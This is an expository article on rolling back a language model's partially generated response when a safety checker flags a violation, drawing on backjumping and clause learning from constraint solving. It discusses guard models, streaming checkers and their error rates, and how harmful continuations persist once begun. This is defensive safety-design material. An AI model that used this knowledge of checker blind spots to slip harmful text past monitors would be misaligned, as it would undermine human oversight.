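# Where to backtrack when a generated response violates a safety constraint

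## Language-model generation, safety checks and rollback

Rollback, also called backtracking, repairs a language model's response while the model is still writing it. If a safety check on the unfinished text detects a violation, the system erases the end of the text and lets the model continue from what remains. Cruder systems stop the response altogether, or wait until it is complete and discard all of it. Rollback can keep the good part, but its designer must decide how far back generation should resume and what, if anything, to carry forward from the failed attempt so that the same violation does not recur.

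Computer scientists have worked on both decisions since the 1970s in constraint satisfaction, the search for a set of choices that obeys many rules. They developed backjumping, which returns directly to a choice that caused the failure, and clause learning, which records the combination of choices that failed. Whether either method carries over to text depends on how a language model generates and on what a safety check can detect.

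### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The system then picks one, either at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the likeliest (greedy decoding). The new token joins the prefix, meaning the part of the response written so far, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. For a prompt $x$ and a response of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole response is

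$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Researchers call this autoregressive generation. Nothing in it revises an earlier token, and every later choice depends on the whole prefix.

That dependence keeps a response on topic, but it also keeps a bad response going. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two open models without safety training, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study paired each of 256 harmful instructions with one refusal and one harmful response, then recorded the probability the model gave each successive token of those responses. For both refusals and harmful responses, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. It stayed well below the values close to 1 that the paper's idealised definition requires, but even 0.5 is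 high for an exact token when many other wordings would do.

Safety training does not reliably stop a model from continuing a harmful response. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests at the start of their turn, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal rates fall sharply once a harmful continuation is under way. The model's internal state still contains information that something is wrong, but ordinary generation does not use it. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, a simple classifier reading the internal state there separated harmful from benign text with over 99.5% accuracy.

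### What a checker receives, and when it runs

A checker classifies a prefix or a response as safe or unsafe. It can be a short program that looks for forbidden strings, or a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a guard model that receives the user's query and all the text so far and returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe. Such a verdict doesn't identify the words at fault, so it doesn't determine the rollback point, the position from which generation resumes. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trains its model with a critic that also returns the category of the violation and the span of tokens where it occurs.

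Many checkers run once, on the finished response. If the system streams the text, the user has already read it by then, and as *PGuard* (2026) points out, no later verdict can undo that. The system can instead hold the whole response back until the check is done, but then the user has to wait. Other checkers run during generation. The one in *SentGuard* (2026) judges each completed sentence before releasing it, while the streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels every token as it appears. CARE hides the latest $b$ tokens from the user in a buffer and runs the guard each time $b/2$ new tokens arrive, so a buffer of 40 tokens means a check every 20.

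A streaming checker cannot use words the model has not generated yet. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this leads checkers to block some text that is sensitive but harmless and to miss some that is harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured both errors for the largest version of their own checker, StreamGuard. It flagged 4.5% of a set of benign responses that share much of their wording with unsafe requests, and failed to flag 4.9% of 813 unsafe responses at any point. Rollback for text therefore cannot rely on the assumption in classical constraint search that the checker is sound, meaning that it never reports a violation where there is none.

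### The value of a prefix

A prefix can be free of anything objectionable and still be heading for trouble. To put a number on this, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, let $r(x, Y) = 1$ if the complete response $Y$ to prompt $x$ is safe and $0$ if it is not. The value of a prefix is then

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = P\big(r(x, Y) = 1 \mid x, y_{1:t}\big),$$

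the probability that the response will end safely if the model continues from that prefix. Before the first token, this is the model's overall chance of answering the prompt safely. At the end it is 0 or 1. In between, the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the model's own probabilities for them. So whenever the value falls, the model has just taken a worse-than-average token, and a better one was available at that step.

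Nobody can compute the value exactly, since that would mean adding up every possible ending, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They complete each prefix 16 times, four times with each of four models, then score each response with a safety judge and average the scores. Their scores measure harm, so a high score corresponds to a low value here. StreamGuard learns to predict that average directly.

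Suppose a user asks why a sourdough loaf came out dense. The values below are invented.

| Response so far | Value |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.99 |
| A dense loaf usually means the dough fermented too briefly. | 0.99 |
| … People who skip this step are | 0.40 |
| … People who skip this step are idiots | 0.00 |

The checker first reports a violation at "idiots", so that position is the detection point. The decisive step is the point after which a safe ending becomes much less likely. Here it came a few words earlier, when the response began a sentence about what such people are. Erasing only "idiots" leaves a prefix that most continuations would still turn into an insult.

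In longer tasks, the gap between a mistake and its first visible sign can be much wider. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, describes one agent whose attempt to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a website in the wrong place, was committed to it by step 6, and got its first error message at step 23. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies value estimates to such runs, counting successful endings rather than safe ones. In two attempts at the same task, the decisive step came at steps 16 and 18, and the first sign of failure came at steps 38 and 41, respectively.

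In other runs, no single step accounts for most of the failure. In one, the first failure signal came at step 30, long before the decisive step at 62, and by then the value had already fallen by 80%. The estimates are also noisy. For example, in one run they rose from 4 successful endings in 8 to 7 in 8, a change within sampling error.

These are individual runs in which each step is a whole action rather than a token, so they show that the gap exists but not how common it is in unsafe text.

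### Violations in a span and violations in the request

The insult in the sourdough answer is a span violation, meaning that it occupies one stretch of an otherwise useful response. *Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pages of good code with a single offensive comment, where discarding everything would be a waste. The right rollback point for the sourdough answer is the end of the first sentence. The value is 0.99 both there and at the very beginning, so going back to the beginning would discard a correct explanation and gain nothing. Going back only one word would be too little. Sel, Keshava and colleagues allow for this in their training data, where the number of tokens to erase covers the violating segment plus any text just before it that belongs to the violation.

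Suppose a user asks for twenty restaurant reviews by invented diners. The response opens with "Here are twenty reviews from happy customers", and the checker reports a violation during the third review, at a sentence praising the soup. That sentence is harmless in itself. If the system erases it, or the whole third review, the model will write another fake review in its place. This is a request-level violation because the response should not supply the reviews at all, and the value fell when the response opened by agreeing. The system has to roll back to the start of the response, where the model can still decline or offer to draft a note asking real customers for their opinions.

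A guard model might return the same verdict at the same position in both cases, so the detection point alone is not enough to determine how far to backtrack.

### What rollback erases

To compute the next token, a model needs stored information about every earlier one. In the attention layers of a standard model, this information is two vectors per token, a key and a value (unrelated to the value of a prefix). Software keeps them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each step. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, states that once the model has processed a token, later tokens never change what the cache holds for it. This makes rollback easy, because cutting the cache back to its first $t$ entries restores the state the model was in after token $t$.

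Some newer models mix attention layers with recurrent layers, which fold each token into one state of fixed size. There is no efficient way to reverse that update, as *ReplaySSM* (2026) explains, so the system must save copies of the state along the way. *Tandem* (2026) gives an example in which the system needs to resume after token 350 but its latest copy is from token 300, so it must process 50 tokens again. In the model studied there, the recurrent state takes 50.25 MiB and the attention cache takes 32 KiB per token, so one saved copy uses as much memory as about 1,600 tokens of cache. Keeping every position available as a rollback point therefore takes a lot of memory on such a model.

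Rollback can also remove the failed text from the user's view but leave it in the model's context. CARE removes it from both by clearing the buffer and cutting back the cache. In the method of Sel, Keshava and colleagues, the model emits a command to go back by some number of tokens, and the output software removes those tokens from what the user sees. The cache stays as it was, so the model continues with the failed text still in its context. The reset method in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the failed text in context too. This can happen by accident. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) showed that text an application has deleted from its transcript can still steer the model if the old cache remains.

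### Retrying from the same prefix

If the system erases the failed text completely and retries with the same prompt and prefix, the model computes the same probabilities, so the new attempt is another draw from the same distribution. With a perfect checker, each attempt from a prefix of value $V$ ends safely with probability $V$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-V)^k$. Five attempts all fail about 1% of the time at $V = 0.6$ and 77% of the time at $V = 0.05$, so retrying works much better from a rollback point with a high $V$. Under greedy decoding, retrying does not work at all because the same context yields the same text.

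Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, observed a similar effect in a small tool-calling agent, built on a half-billion-parameter model and run with greedy decoding on 24 tasks. When failed calls stayed in the transcript, 31% of them were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the system deleted each failed call before the retry, 80% were. Gumaan notes that sampling would add some variety, but the results for CARE suggest that it may not add enough. With no intervention, 12.28% of responses were harmful. Rolling back 40 tokens and resampling up to five times reduced this only to 10.06%. When the model instead filled the erased stretch with a short criticism of its own mistake, the rate fell to 4.53%, so most of the improvement came from changing the context. Both rollback results used the same 40-token distance, though, so plain retrying may have done poorly partly because it did not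 go back far enough.

Leaving the failed text in the context often makes a model more likely to repeat it. Across six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, Gumaan found that a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54, measured over a fixed set of candidate calls. The presence of the call's wording alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar effect in small code models. When the models could see their failed program, 33% to 68% of their new attempts were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 2% to 14% when they started fresh.

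Larger models seem less prone to this. Gumaan's effect shrank with size within each model family. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested models that revised text after being told exactly how it missed its constraints, and one strong model had no failures on one of the three kinds of constraint. But among the runs that did fail, 79% to 90% repeated a complete earlier output, depending on the kind of constraint.

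Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it, but not by including the failed text. A system can also record the failure outside the context. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), a study of rollback in code generation, applies a decay factor of 0.9 during regeneration to make continuations that have already failed less likely. It uses tests to decide whether a prefix is bad, and the model's uncertainty to help decide where to roll back to.

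## Proofs about returning to the cause of a dead end

A system that doesn't roll back far enough can run into the same violation on every retry. Constraint search has the same problem, but its rules are exact, so researchers could prove where a search should return to and what it loses by returning somewhere else.

### Constraint satisfaction and thrashing

A constraint-satisfaction problem has variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, a finite set of possible values for each variable, and constraints that each specify which combinations of values certain variables may take. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. Timetabling, map colouring and crossword filling are examples.

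The basic search method assigns values to variables one at a time. It tests each candidate value against the choices already made and keeps the first one that breaks no constraint. If every value of the next variable breaks a constraint, the search has reached a dead end. Chronological backtracking then returns to the most recent choice, whether or not that choice caused the failure, and tries another value there. If that variable has no values left, the search goes back to the choice before it.

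Suppose each variable takes a colour as its value, and the search has set $X_1$ to red and $X_2$ to blue, though $X_2$ could also have been red. $X_3$ and $X_4$ each have three possible values and no constraints. $X_5$ can only be red or blue and must differ from both $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it has no legal value.

Chronological backtracking fills in $X_3$ and $X_4$, reaches the dead end at $X_5$ and returns to $X_4$. The second and third values of $X_4$ lead to the same dead end. The search then changes $X_3$ and tries all three values of $X_4$ again. It reaches the dead end $3 \times 3 = 9$ times before it revises $X_2$. Changing $X_2$ to red allows $X_5$ to be blue. Backjumping reaches the dead end once and returns directly to $X_2$. With ten unconstrained variables between $X_2$ and the dead end instead of two, chronological backtracking would reach the dead end $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times.

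Researchers call this repetition thrashing. *Backtracking algorithms for constraint satisfaction problems* (Dechter and Frost, 1999) describes it as rediscovering the same inconsistencies and the same partial successes. The search repeats a partial success each time it finds that $X_3$ and $X_4$ are fine.

### Why a jump to the cause is safe

A conflict set is a set of earlier choices that together leave the dead-end variable without a legal value. In the example it is $X_1$ = red and $X_2$ = blue. Backjumping returns to the latest choice in the set.

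Dechter and Frost prove that jumping back to $X_h$, the latest variable in the conflict set, skips no solution. Any assignment that keeps the current values of $X_1, \dots, X_h$ contains the whole conflict set, so it leaves the dead-end variable without a legal value. None of these assignments can be a solution, whatever values the variables after $X_h$ take, so the search can discard them all without checking them and change $X_h$.

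They also show that jumping further back, to $X_1$, might skip a solution, because $X_5$ could still be blue with $X_1$ = red alone.

The search can lose solutions if the recorded conflict set is missing a member. Suppose it records only $X_1$ as the cause. It returns to $X_1$, discards red, and never tries the nine solutions in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both red and $X_5$ is blue (one for each setting of $X_3$ and $X_4$). If red was the last value left for $X_1$, the search wrongly reports that the problem has no solution. Adding an unnecessary member, such as $X_4$, to the full conflict set would waste time because the search would return there first, but it would not lose any solutions.

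The proof also needs a sound checker. Suppose $X_5$ could be green as well, but a faulty test rejected green. Then $X_1$ = red and $X_2$ = blue would not be a conflict set, and the jump would discard solutions in which $X_5$ is green.

### How the methods find the cause

The early methods differ mainly in how they work out the conflict set. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that analysed electrical circuits by deducing facts from rules. The program stored each deduced fact with a justification, which listed the rule and the earlier facts used to deduce it. When a line of reasoning failed, the program traced the justifications back to the facts and assumptions behind the failure and used them to narrow the search. Stallman and Sussman named this dependency-directed backtracking.

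Dependency-directed backtracking keeps every nogood, a recorded combination of choices that cannot be part of any solution, so the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem (Ginsberg, 1993, *Dynamic Backtracking*).

Gaschnig's backjumping, from 1979, stores only one number per variable. The search tests each value of $X_5$ against $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on in order until it finds a clash. It then records the index of the latest variable that any of these tests reached. Since red clashes with $X_1$ and blue clashes with $X_2$, the search records 2 and returns to $X_2$.

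However, this method jumps only from the original dead end. If the variable it returns to has no values left, the search goes back just one step. That variable's current value had passed its tests against every earlier variable, so its number always points to the variable immediately before it.

Dechter's graph-based backjumping, from 1990, uses only which variables share a constraint, not the individual tests. From a dead end, it returns to the most recent variable that shares a constraint with the dead-end variable. If that one has no values left, it continues to the most recent variable that shares a constraint with either of them, and so on. This is less precise than using the tests because two variables can share a constraint even when their current values don't conflict. In an example from Dechter and Frost, $X_6$ must differ from $X_2$, which is blue. The method counts $X_2$ as a possible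 cause even though blue was never an option for $X_6$.

The search can easily lose a member of the conflict set on these later jumps. In another of their examples, a dead end at $X_7$ sends the search back to $X_5$ and then to $X_4$, and both run out of values. The only earlier variable that shares a constraint with $X_4$ is $X_1$. But $X_7$ shares a constraint with $X_3$, and a new value for $X_3$ might have allowed a value for $X_7$. Jumping from $X_4$ to $X_1$ would skip $X_3$, so the search has to keep track of every variable that has failed since it began retreating.

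Prosser (1993), in *Hybrid Algorithms for the Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, combined records of actual conflicts with repeated jumps. In his conflict-directed backjumping, each variable $X_i$ has a set $C_i$ of the earlier variables whose values ruled out one of its own. When $X_i$ has no values left, the search returns to the latest member, $X_h$, and merges the two sets:

$$C_h \leftarrow (C_h \cup C_i) \setminus \{X_h\}.$$

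Suppose $X_5$ conflicts with $X_1$ and $X_3$. The search returns to $X_3$ and adds $X_1$ to the conflict set of $X_3$. If $X_3$ has no other values, the search jumps to $X_1$. Gaschnig's method would step back to $X_2$ instead, and then try the values of $X_3$ again.

Merging also makes the repeated jumps safe. When $X_3$ runs out of values, the search has recorded why each one failed. With $X_3$ itself left out, those reasons together rule out every value of $X_3$, so they form a conflict set for $X_3$ and the same proof applies again.

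Prosser describes a faulty variant that discards the dead end's other conflicts when it jumps back. Suppose a dead-end variable conflicts with $X_3$ and $X_5$, and $X_5$ had earlier conflicted only with $X_1$. The search returns to $X_5$, finds no values left and jumps to $X_1$, skipping any solution it could have reached by changing $X_3$.

Prosser compared the methods on a logic puzzle with 25 variables and 122 constraints, searched in 450 variable orders. Chronological backtracking visited 746,728 nodes of the search tree on average, Gaschnig's method 92,842, and conflict-directed backjumping 11,106. Conflict-directed backjumping also needed fewer constraint tests than Gaschnig's method in all 450 orders.

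### Keeping the choices in between

All of these methods erase the choices they jump over, even if nothing was wrong with them. Ginsberg designed dynamic backtracking to avoid this, and illustrates it with a map of five countries, three colours and invented borders:

1. The search colours Albania red, Bulgaria yellow, Czechoslovakia blue and Denmark blue. England borders Albania, Bulgaria and Denmark, so it has no colour left.
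2. The search returns to Denmark and records that Denmark cannot be blue while Albania and Bulgaria keep their colours. Denmark borders both of them, so red and yellow are not possible either.
3. The search returns to Bulgaria, the later of those two. Ordinary backjumping would erase Czechoslovakia's colour on the way. Dynamic backtracking keeps it and moves Bulgaria after Czechoslovakia in the order.
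4. It deletes the recorded reasons that depended on Bulgaria being yellow, and keeps the others, such as the fact that Denmark cannot be red while Albania is.
5. It records that Bulgaria cannot be yellow while Albania is red, and colours Bulgaria red. Denmark and England can then take yellow and blue.

Ginsberg proves that the method always finishes and finds a solution if there is one. In tests on 19 crossword grids, with 100 attempts at each and a limit of 1,000 backtracks per attempt, it succeeded more often than backjumping on six grids and equally often on the other 13. On one of the harder grids, it succeeded 99 times and backjumping succeeded 14 times.

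Keeping the later choices can also be a mistake. Ginsberg describes a map in which the search colours $A$ and $B$, then an easy region next to them, and then gets stuck in a different region. Dynamic backtracking returns to $B$ but keeps the colours in the easy region, which limit what $B$ can be. Erasing those colours would have made the repair easier. In the worst such case, dynamic backtracking performed about four times worse.

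The proof requires the search to return to the latest choice in the conflict set. If it could return to an older one, it might delete a record it still needed and enter a loop. Ginsberg thought such loops would be rare in practice, and suggested several criteria for choosing more freely: how many records the change would invalidate, how many untried values the variable has, and how directly it bears on the failure. He wrote that he had "no idea" how to weigh these criteria.

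### Looking ahead instead of jumping back

Backjumping is useful when irrelevant choices come between the cause of a dead end and the dead end itself, but a search can sometimes avoid this by ordering its variables differently. If the search in the first example had used the order $X_1, X_2, X_5, X_3, X_4$, it would have reached the dead end immediately after choosing $X_2$, and chronological backtracking would have correctly returned to $X_2$.

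*Conflict-Directed Backjumping Revisited* (Chen and van Beek, 2001) proves that for any run of conflict-directed backjumping, there is a variable order in which chronological backtracking visits no more nodes than that run. Nobody knows that order in advance, but the common rule of always picking the variable with the fewest remaining values tends to bring conflicting variables closer together in the order.

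A search can also use forward checking, which deletes values from later variables as soon as an earlier choice rules them out. In the example, setting $X_2$ to blue would leave $X_5$ with no values, so the search would revise $X_2$ before it reached $X_3$. In Prosser's tests, forward checking alone reduced the average number of nodes from 746,728 to 4,092. Adding conflict-directed backjumping reduced it to 1,128.

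Backjumping helps less when lookahead is stronger. Chen and van Beek make this exact by giving each jump a level. A jump from a variable whose values all fail immediately has level 1. If the search then has to jump again from the variable it returned to, that jump has level 2, and so on. They relate these levels to strong $k$-consistency, which means that any legal assignment to fewer than $k$ variables can be extended to one more variable without breaking a constraint. A search that enforces this property after every choice never visits more nodes than a search whose jumps are limited to level $k$.

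Chen and van Beek construct problems on which backjumping still visits exponentially fewer nodes than lookahead of any fixed strength, but they also show that a different variable order reverses the result. The two techniques can also interfere with each other. Prosser's *Domain Filtering Can Degrade Intelligent Backtracking Search* (1993) showed that removing values that could never work sometimes made backjumping perform worse.

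By 1996, Bessière and Régin had conjectured that backjumping was useless once a search had strong lookahead and a good variable order. Chen and van Beek tested this by adding conflict-directed backjumping to a search that already had both. On random problems it did not help, and on the harder sets it made the search roughly 10% slower. On 30 logistics problems from a planning competition, it helped in about a third of cases. One problem took 0.3 seconds instead of 264, and another, which lookahead alone had not solved in 20 hours, took about three minutes. On 100 crossword problems, it made little difference to about 85% and sped up the rest by orders of magnitude. Backjumping therefore helped on a minority of hard, structured problems and slowed the search only slightly elsewhere.

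*Last Conflict based Reasoning* (Lecoutre, Sais and colleagues, 2006) later presented a simpler, efficient alternative to backjumping, which is to use past conflicts to choose the next variable.

### Tokens as variables

None of these papers discusses text, so applying their definitions to it is an extrapolation. In the most literal translation, each token position is a variable, the model's vocabulary is its set of possible values, and the safety rule is a constraint.

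Generated text almost never reaches a real dead end, where every possible next token fails, because a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens and usually at least one of them leads somewhere harmless. Even the unfinished sentence in the sourdough answer still had a value of 0.40. A strict search for the cause would therefore erase only "idiots", the first token that made a safe ending impossible, even though another insult would probably follow. For text, a rollback rule has to consider how likely a safe ending is, not just whether one exists.

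Another problem is that every token depends on all the earlier ones. If a conflict set had to include everything that influenced the failure, it would contain the whole prefix. Its latest member would be the token just before the failure, so every backjump would go back only one step. Ginsberg points out that in constraint search, backjumping becomes ordinary depth-first search if the recorded reason for each failure lists every earlier variable. Chen and van Beek give an example in which each conflict set contains all the earlier variables, so every jump goes back only one variable.

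However, a token can influence the wording of a violation without being needed for it. Suppose a rule forbids giving out a certain person's phone number. The greeting at the start of the response affects the probability of every later token, but giving out the number breaks the rule whatever the greeting was. A useful conflict set for text would contain only the tokens needed for the violation.

The fixed order of tokens removes one alternative to backjumping. A constraint solver can bring $X_5$ forward and discover the conflict early, but an autoregressive model cannot choose token 40 before token 39. It can still look ahead with a checker such as StreamGuard, which predicts where a prefix is heading and so does roughly the job of forward checking. A system could also make risky decisions early, such as whether to fulfil a request, before writing the answer. If neither works well, backjumping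 is more useful in text generation than in a solver with good lookahead.

A jump in text also discards everything after the rollback point. Dynamic backtracking could keep Czechoslovakia blue because its colour did not depend on Bulgaria's, but the later part of a response usually depends on the earlier part. If a system replaced an early sentence and kept the later ones, the later ones might refer to things that were no longer there. The model would also have to process the kept text again, because the keys and values stored for that text depend on the sentence that changed. The kept text might also limit the repair, as on Ginsberg's difficult map. A system can sometimes keep a later paragraph or a block of code, but only after checking that it still fits.

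### When a response could have a small conflict set

The definition can be adapted to allow for probabilities. Divide a response into parts, and let $S$ be a few of them. $S$ works as an approximate conflict set if

$$P(\text{safe ending} \mid S \text{ stays, everything else is rewritten}) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. In the classical definition, no solution at all contains $S$.

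For $S$ to be small, a few parts of the response must be enough to make a violation almost certain, however the model rewrites the rest. For a jump to save any work, the latest of those parts must also come well before the detection point. The system must also be able to identify these parts, and even a critic that marks a span may mark where the violation appeared rather than what led to it.

The fake restaurant reviews meet the first two conditions. The decisions behind that response might look like this:

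| Decision | Choice | Needed for the violation? |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | Agree to write fake reviews | Yes |
| $D_2$ | Present them as a numbered list | No |
| $D_3$ | Make the third reviewer a regular customer | No |
| $D_4$ | Have that reviewer praise the soup | No |

Chronological backtracking would revise $D_4$, then $D_3$, then $D_2$, and the response would still consist of fake reviews. Those three decisions play the same role as $X_3$ and $X_4$ in the first example, so the search should jump to $D_1$.

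This structure is hard to see at the level of tokens. "Here are twenty reviews" and "Sure, I've written these for you" both express $D_1$, and replacing any one word with a synonym leaves the decision unchanged. Thousands of token sequences would therefore count as new attempts while repeating the same mistake. Sentences are better units because there are far fewer of them and a checker can usually judge a whole sentence. Decisions are better still when one choice affects many sentences, but someone has to extract them from the text, and an extraction error can leave the real cause out of the conflict set.

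Testing a proposed conflict set is difficult too. To test $D_1$ alone, the system would have to keep it and rewrite everything else, including anything that came before it. An autoregressive model can't easily do that, but it can keep a whole prefix and rewrite what follows. This is enough for a single jump, because in Dechter and Frost's version of the proof, the search needs only the shortest prefix that makes the dead end unavoidable. The closest equivalent in text is the shortest prefix whose value is near zero, and the system should resume just before the last part of that prefix.

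Sampling can only estimate that value. If 16 completions from a prefix all end in violations, the prefix's true value could still be as high as 0.17 at 95% confidence. The 16 violations are good evidence for rolling back further, but they do not prove that the prefix has no safe completions.

A wrong guess about the cause usually does less harm in text than in constraint search. When a solver jumps back too far, it can lose solutions permanently, because it never tries the discarded value again with the same earlier choices. A language model that goes back too far loses some good text, but it can write something similar on the next attempt unless the system has banned that text. Even in theorem proving, losing some solutions can be worthwhile. *Constraint Learning for Non-Confluent Proof Search* (Rawson, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2026) describes a restriction on backtracking that made a prover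 miss some proofs but improved its performance in many cases.

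## Proofs and solver tests on learning from a dead end

Backjumping uses the cause of a dead end to decide where to return, and later discards it. If the same combination of choices comes up elsewhere, the search has to fail on it again. Clause learning turns the cause into a new constraint and keeps it. Modern solvers use each learned constraint to rule out choices in advance and, unlike dependency-directed backtracking, later delete most of what they have learned. Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) point out in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* that these solvers now routinely handle problems with millions of variables.

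### From a conflict to a record

These solvers work on satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which every variable is true or false. A literal is a variable, such as $a$, or its negation, $\lnot a$. A clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. The clause $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$ means that $a$ and $c$ cannot both be true, so it expresses the nogood "$a$ true and $c$ true".

Marques-Silva and Sakallah introduced this approach, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), in 1996 in a solver called GRASP. Chaff, a solver from 2001, made it much faster by reducing the work of finding forced values, and later solvers kept most of Chaff's design.

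A CDCL solver alternates between decisions and propagation. In a decision, it picks a variable and guesses its value, which starts a new decision level. In propagation, it looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal has to be true, so the solver sets it and stores the clause as the reason. These reasons make up the implication graph, which has an arrow from each assignment to every assignment it helped force.

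Take three clauses:

$$(\lnot a \lor \lnot c \lor d), \qquad (\lnot c \lor e), \qquad (\lnot d \lor \lnot e).$$

The solver decides that $a$ is true, then $b$, then $c$. The first two decisions force nothing, but the third forces both $d$ and $e$:

| Assignment | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ true | 1 | decision |
| $b$ true | 2 | decision |
| $c$ true | 3 | decision |
| $d$ true | 3 | $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c \lor d)$ |
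| $e$ true | 3 | $(\lnot c \lor e)$ |

Now every literal in $(\lnot d \lor \lnot e)$ is false, which is a conflict. To find its cause, the solver works backwards through the reasons using the resolution rule, which infers $(A \lor B)$ from $(x \lor A)$ and $(\lnot x \lor B)$. The rule is valid because $x$ can satisfy only one of the two clauses, so $A$ or $B$ must be true to satisfy the other.

1. The solver starts with the violated clause, $(\lnot d \lor \lnot e)$.
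2. The latest assignment in it is $e$. Resolving with the reason for $e$ gives $(\lnot c \lor \lnot d)$.
3. The latest assignment is now $d$. Resolving with the reason for $d$ gives $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$.

The solver stops here because the clause contains only one literal from level 3. That literal marks the first unique implication point (UIP). A UIP is an assignment at the current level that lies on every path from that level's decision to the conflict, and the first UIP is the one closest to the conflict. Here it is $c$, the only assignment where the paths through $d$ and $e$ meet.

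The first UIP need not be a decision. Suppose $c$ had forced another variable, $f$, and $f$ had then forced $d$ and $e$. The solver would stop at $f$ and learn $(\lnot a \lor \lnot f)$. This clause is more useful than $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$ because it rules out every way of reaching $f$ while $a$ is true, including through $c$.

After learning $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$, the solver returns to level 1, the second-highest level in the clause. It keeps $a$ and drops $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$. The new clause immediately forces $c$ to be false.

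Conflict-directed backjumping would have returned to $c$, the latest member of the conflict set, and kept $b$. CDCL returns to the earliest level at which the learned clause forces a different choice. Here that is level 1, because the clause forces nothing at level 0, before $a$ has a value. Returning to level 1 puts the solver in the state it would have reached if it had had the clause from the start, when it would have set $c$ to false right after $a$, before assigning $b$.

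A classical search that jumped past the latest culprit could lose solutions, but CDCL rules out nothing by jumping back to level 1. Only the new clause excludes assignments, and only those in which $a$ and $c$ are both true. The solver can still make $b$ true again. CDCL decides where to resume separately from what to rule out, so a poor return point can slow the search without losing solutions.

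### What the proofs guarantee

*Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (Atserias, Fichte and Thurley, 2014) explains why learning a clause removes no solutions. Each learned clause follows by resolution from clauses the solver already has, so every assignment that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies the learned ones. The example can be checked directly. If $a$ and $c$ were both true, then $d$ and $e$ would have to be true as well, and the third clause forbids that.

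The search is also guaranteed to end. A learned clause is false under the assignment that produced it, and it contains only one variable from the latest level. Atserias and colleagues note that these properties prevent the solver from learning the same clause twice. A finite set of variables allows only finitely many clauses, so the solver eventually finds a solution or proves that there is none.

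Other proofs concern how much work learning can save. DPLL, a solver that propagates and backtracks chronologically but learns nothing, can only produce tree-like resolution proofs, which must derive each intermediate conclusion again every time they use it. General resolution can reuse conclusions, which for some problems keeps the proof to a manageable length when a tree-like proof would grow exponentially.

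Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved that CDCL can match general resolution if the solver always makes the best possible decisions and restarts, dropping all its decisions but keeping its learned clauses. According to *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (Vinyals, Li and colleagues, 2023), if a problem with $n$ variables has a resolution proof of length $L$, the original analysis gives a CDCL proof of at most about $n^4L$ steps, and Beyersdorff and Böhm later reduced the factor to $n^3$. Vinyals and colleagues showed that some overhead is unavoidable, since some problems have resolution proofs of linear length but need CDCL proofs of quadratic length. Conversely, *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) proves that a CDCL proof is never shorter than the shortest resolution proof by more than a factor of $n$.

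Because no real solver makes the best possible decisions, Atserias and colleagues studied one that decides at random. If a contradictory problem has a resolution proof in which no clause contains more than $k$ literals, their solver detects the contradiction with high probability within about $n^{2k+2}$ conflicts and restarts. Their result assumes that the solver restarts often and never deletes a learned clause.

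Samar and colleagues removed the randomness too, for one family of problems. Each problem encodes the impossible claim that a finite ordered set has no smallest item. A completely specified CDCL solver refutes these problems in polynomial time, while DPLL needs exponential time however well it chooses its variables. The CDCL solver restarts after every conflict and decides first on variables from the most recently learned clause. That focus seems to matter in practice as well. Samar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an existing solver solved these problems in polynomial time with a strong preference for recent conflicts, but not with a weak one.

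Unless P = NP, no deterministic algorithm always finds short resolution proofs efficiently, so no such result can cover every problem. It is also unknown whether CDCL needs restarts to match general resolution. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) lists this as an open question, and it was still open when Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2023.

### Several valid records of the same conflict

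A forced value can have more than one possible reason, so one conflict can lead to several different records. Drescher, Gebser and colleagues (2010), in *Heuristics in Conflict Resolution*, give an example in which a conflict at level 3 yields any of these nogoods, depending on which reasons the solver follows:

| Forbidden combination | Level the solver returns to |
|---|---|
| $s$ true | 0 |
| $s$ true, $p$ false | 1 |
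| $r$ true, $q$ true, $p$ false | 2 |

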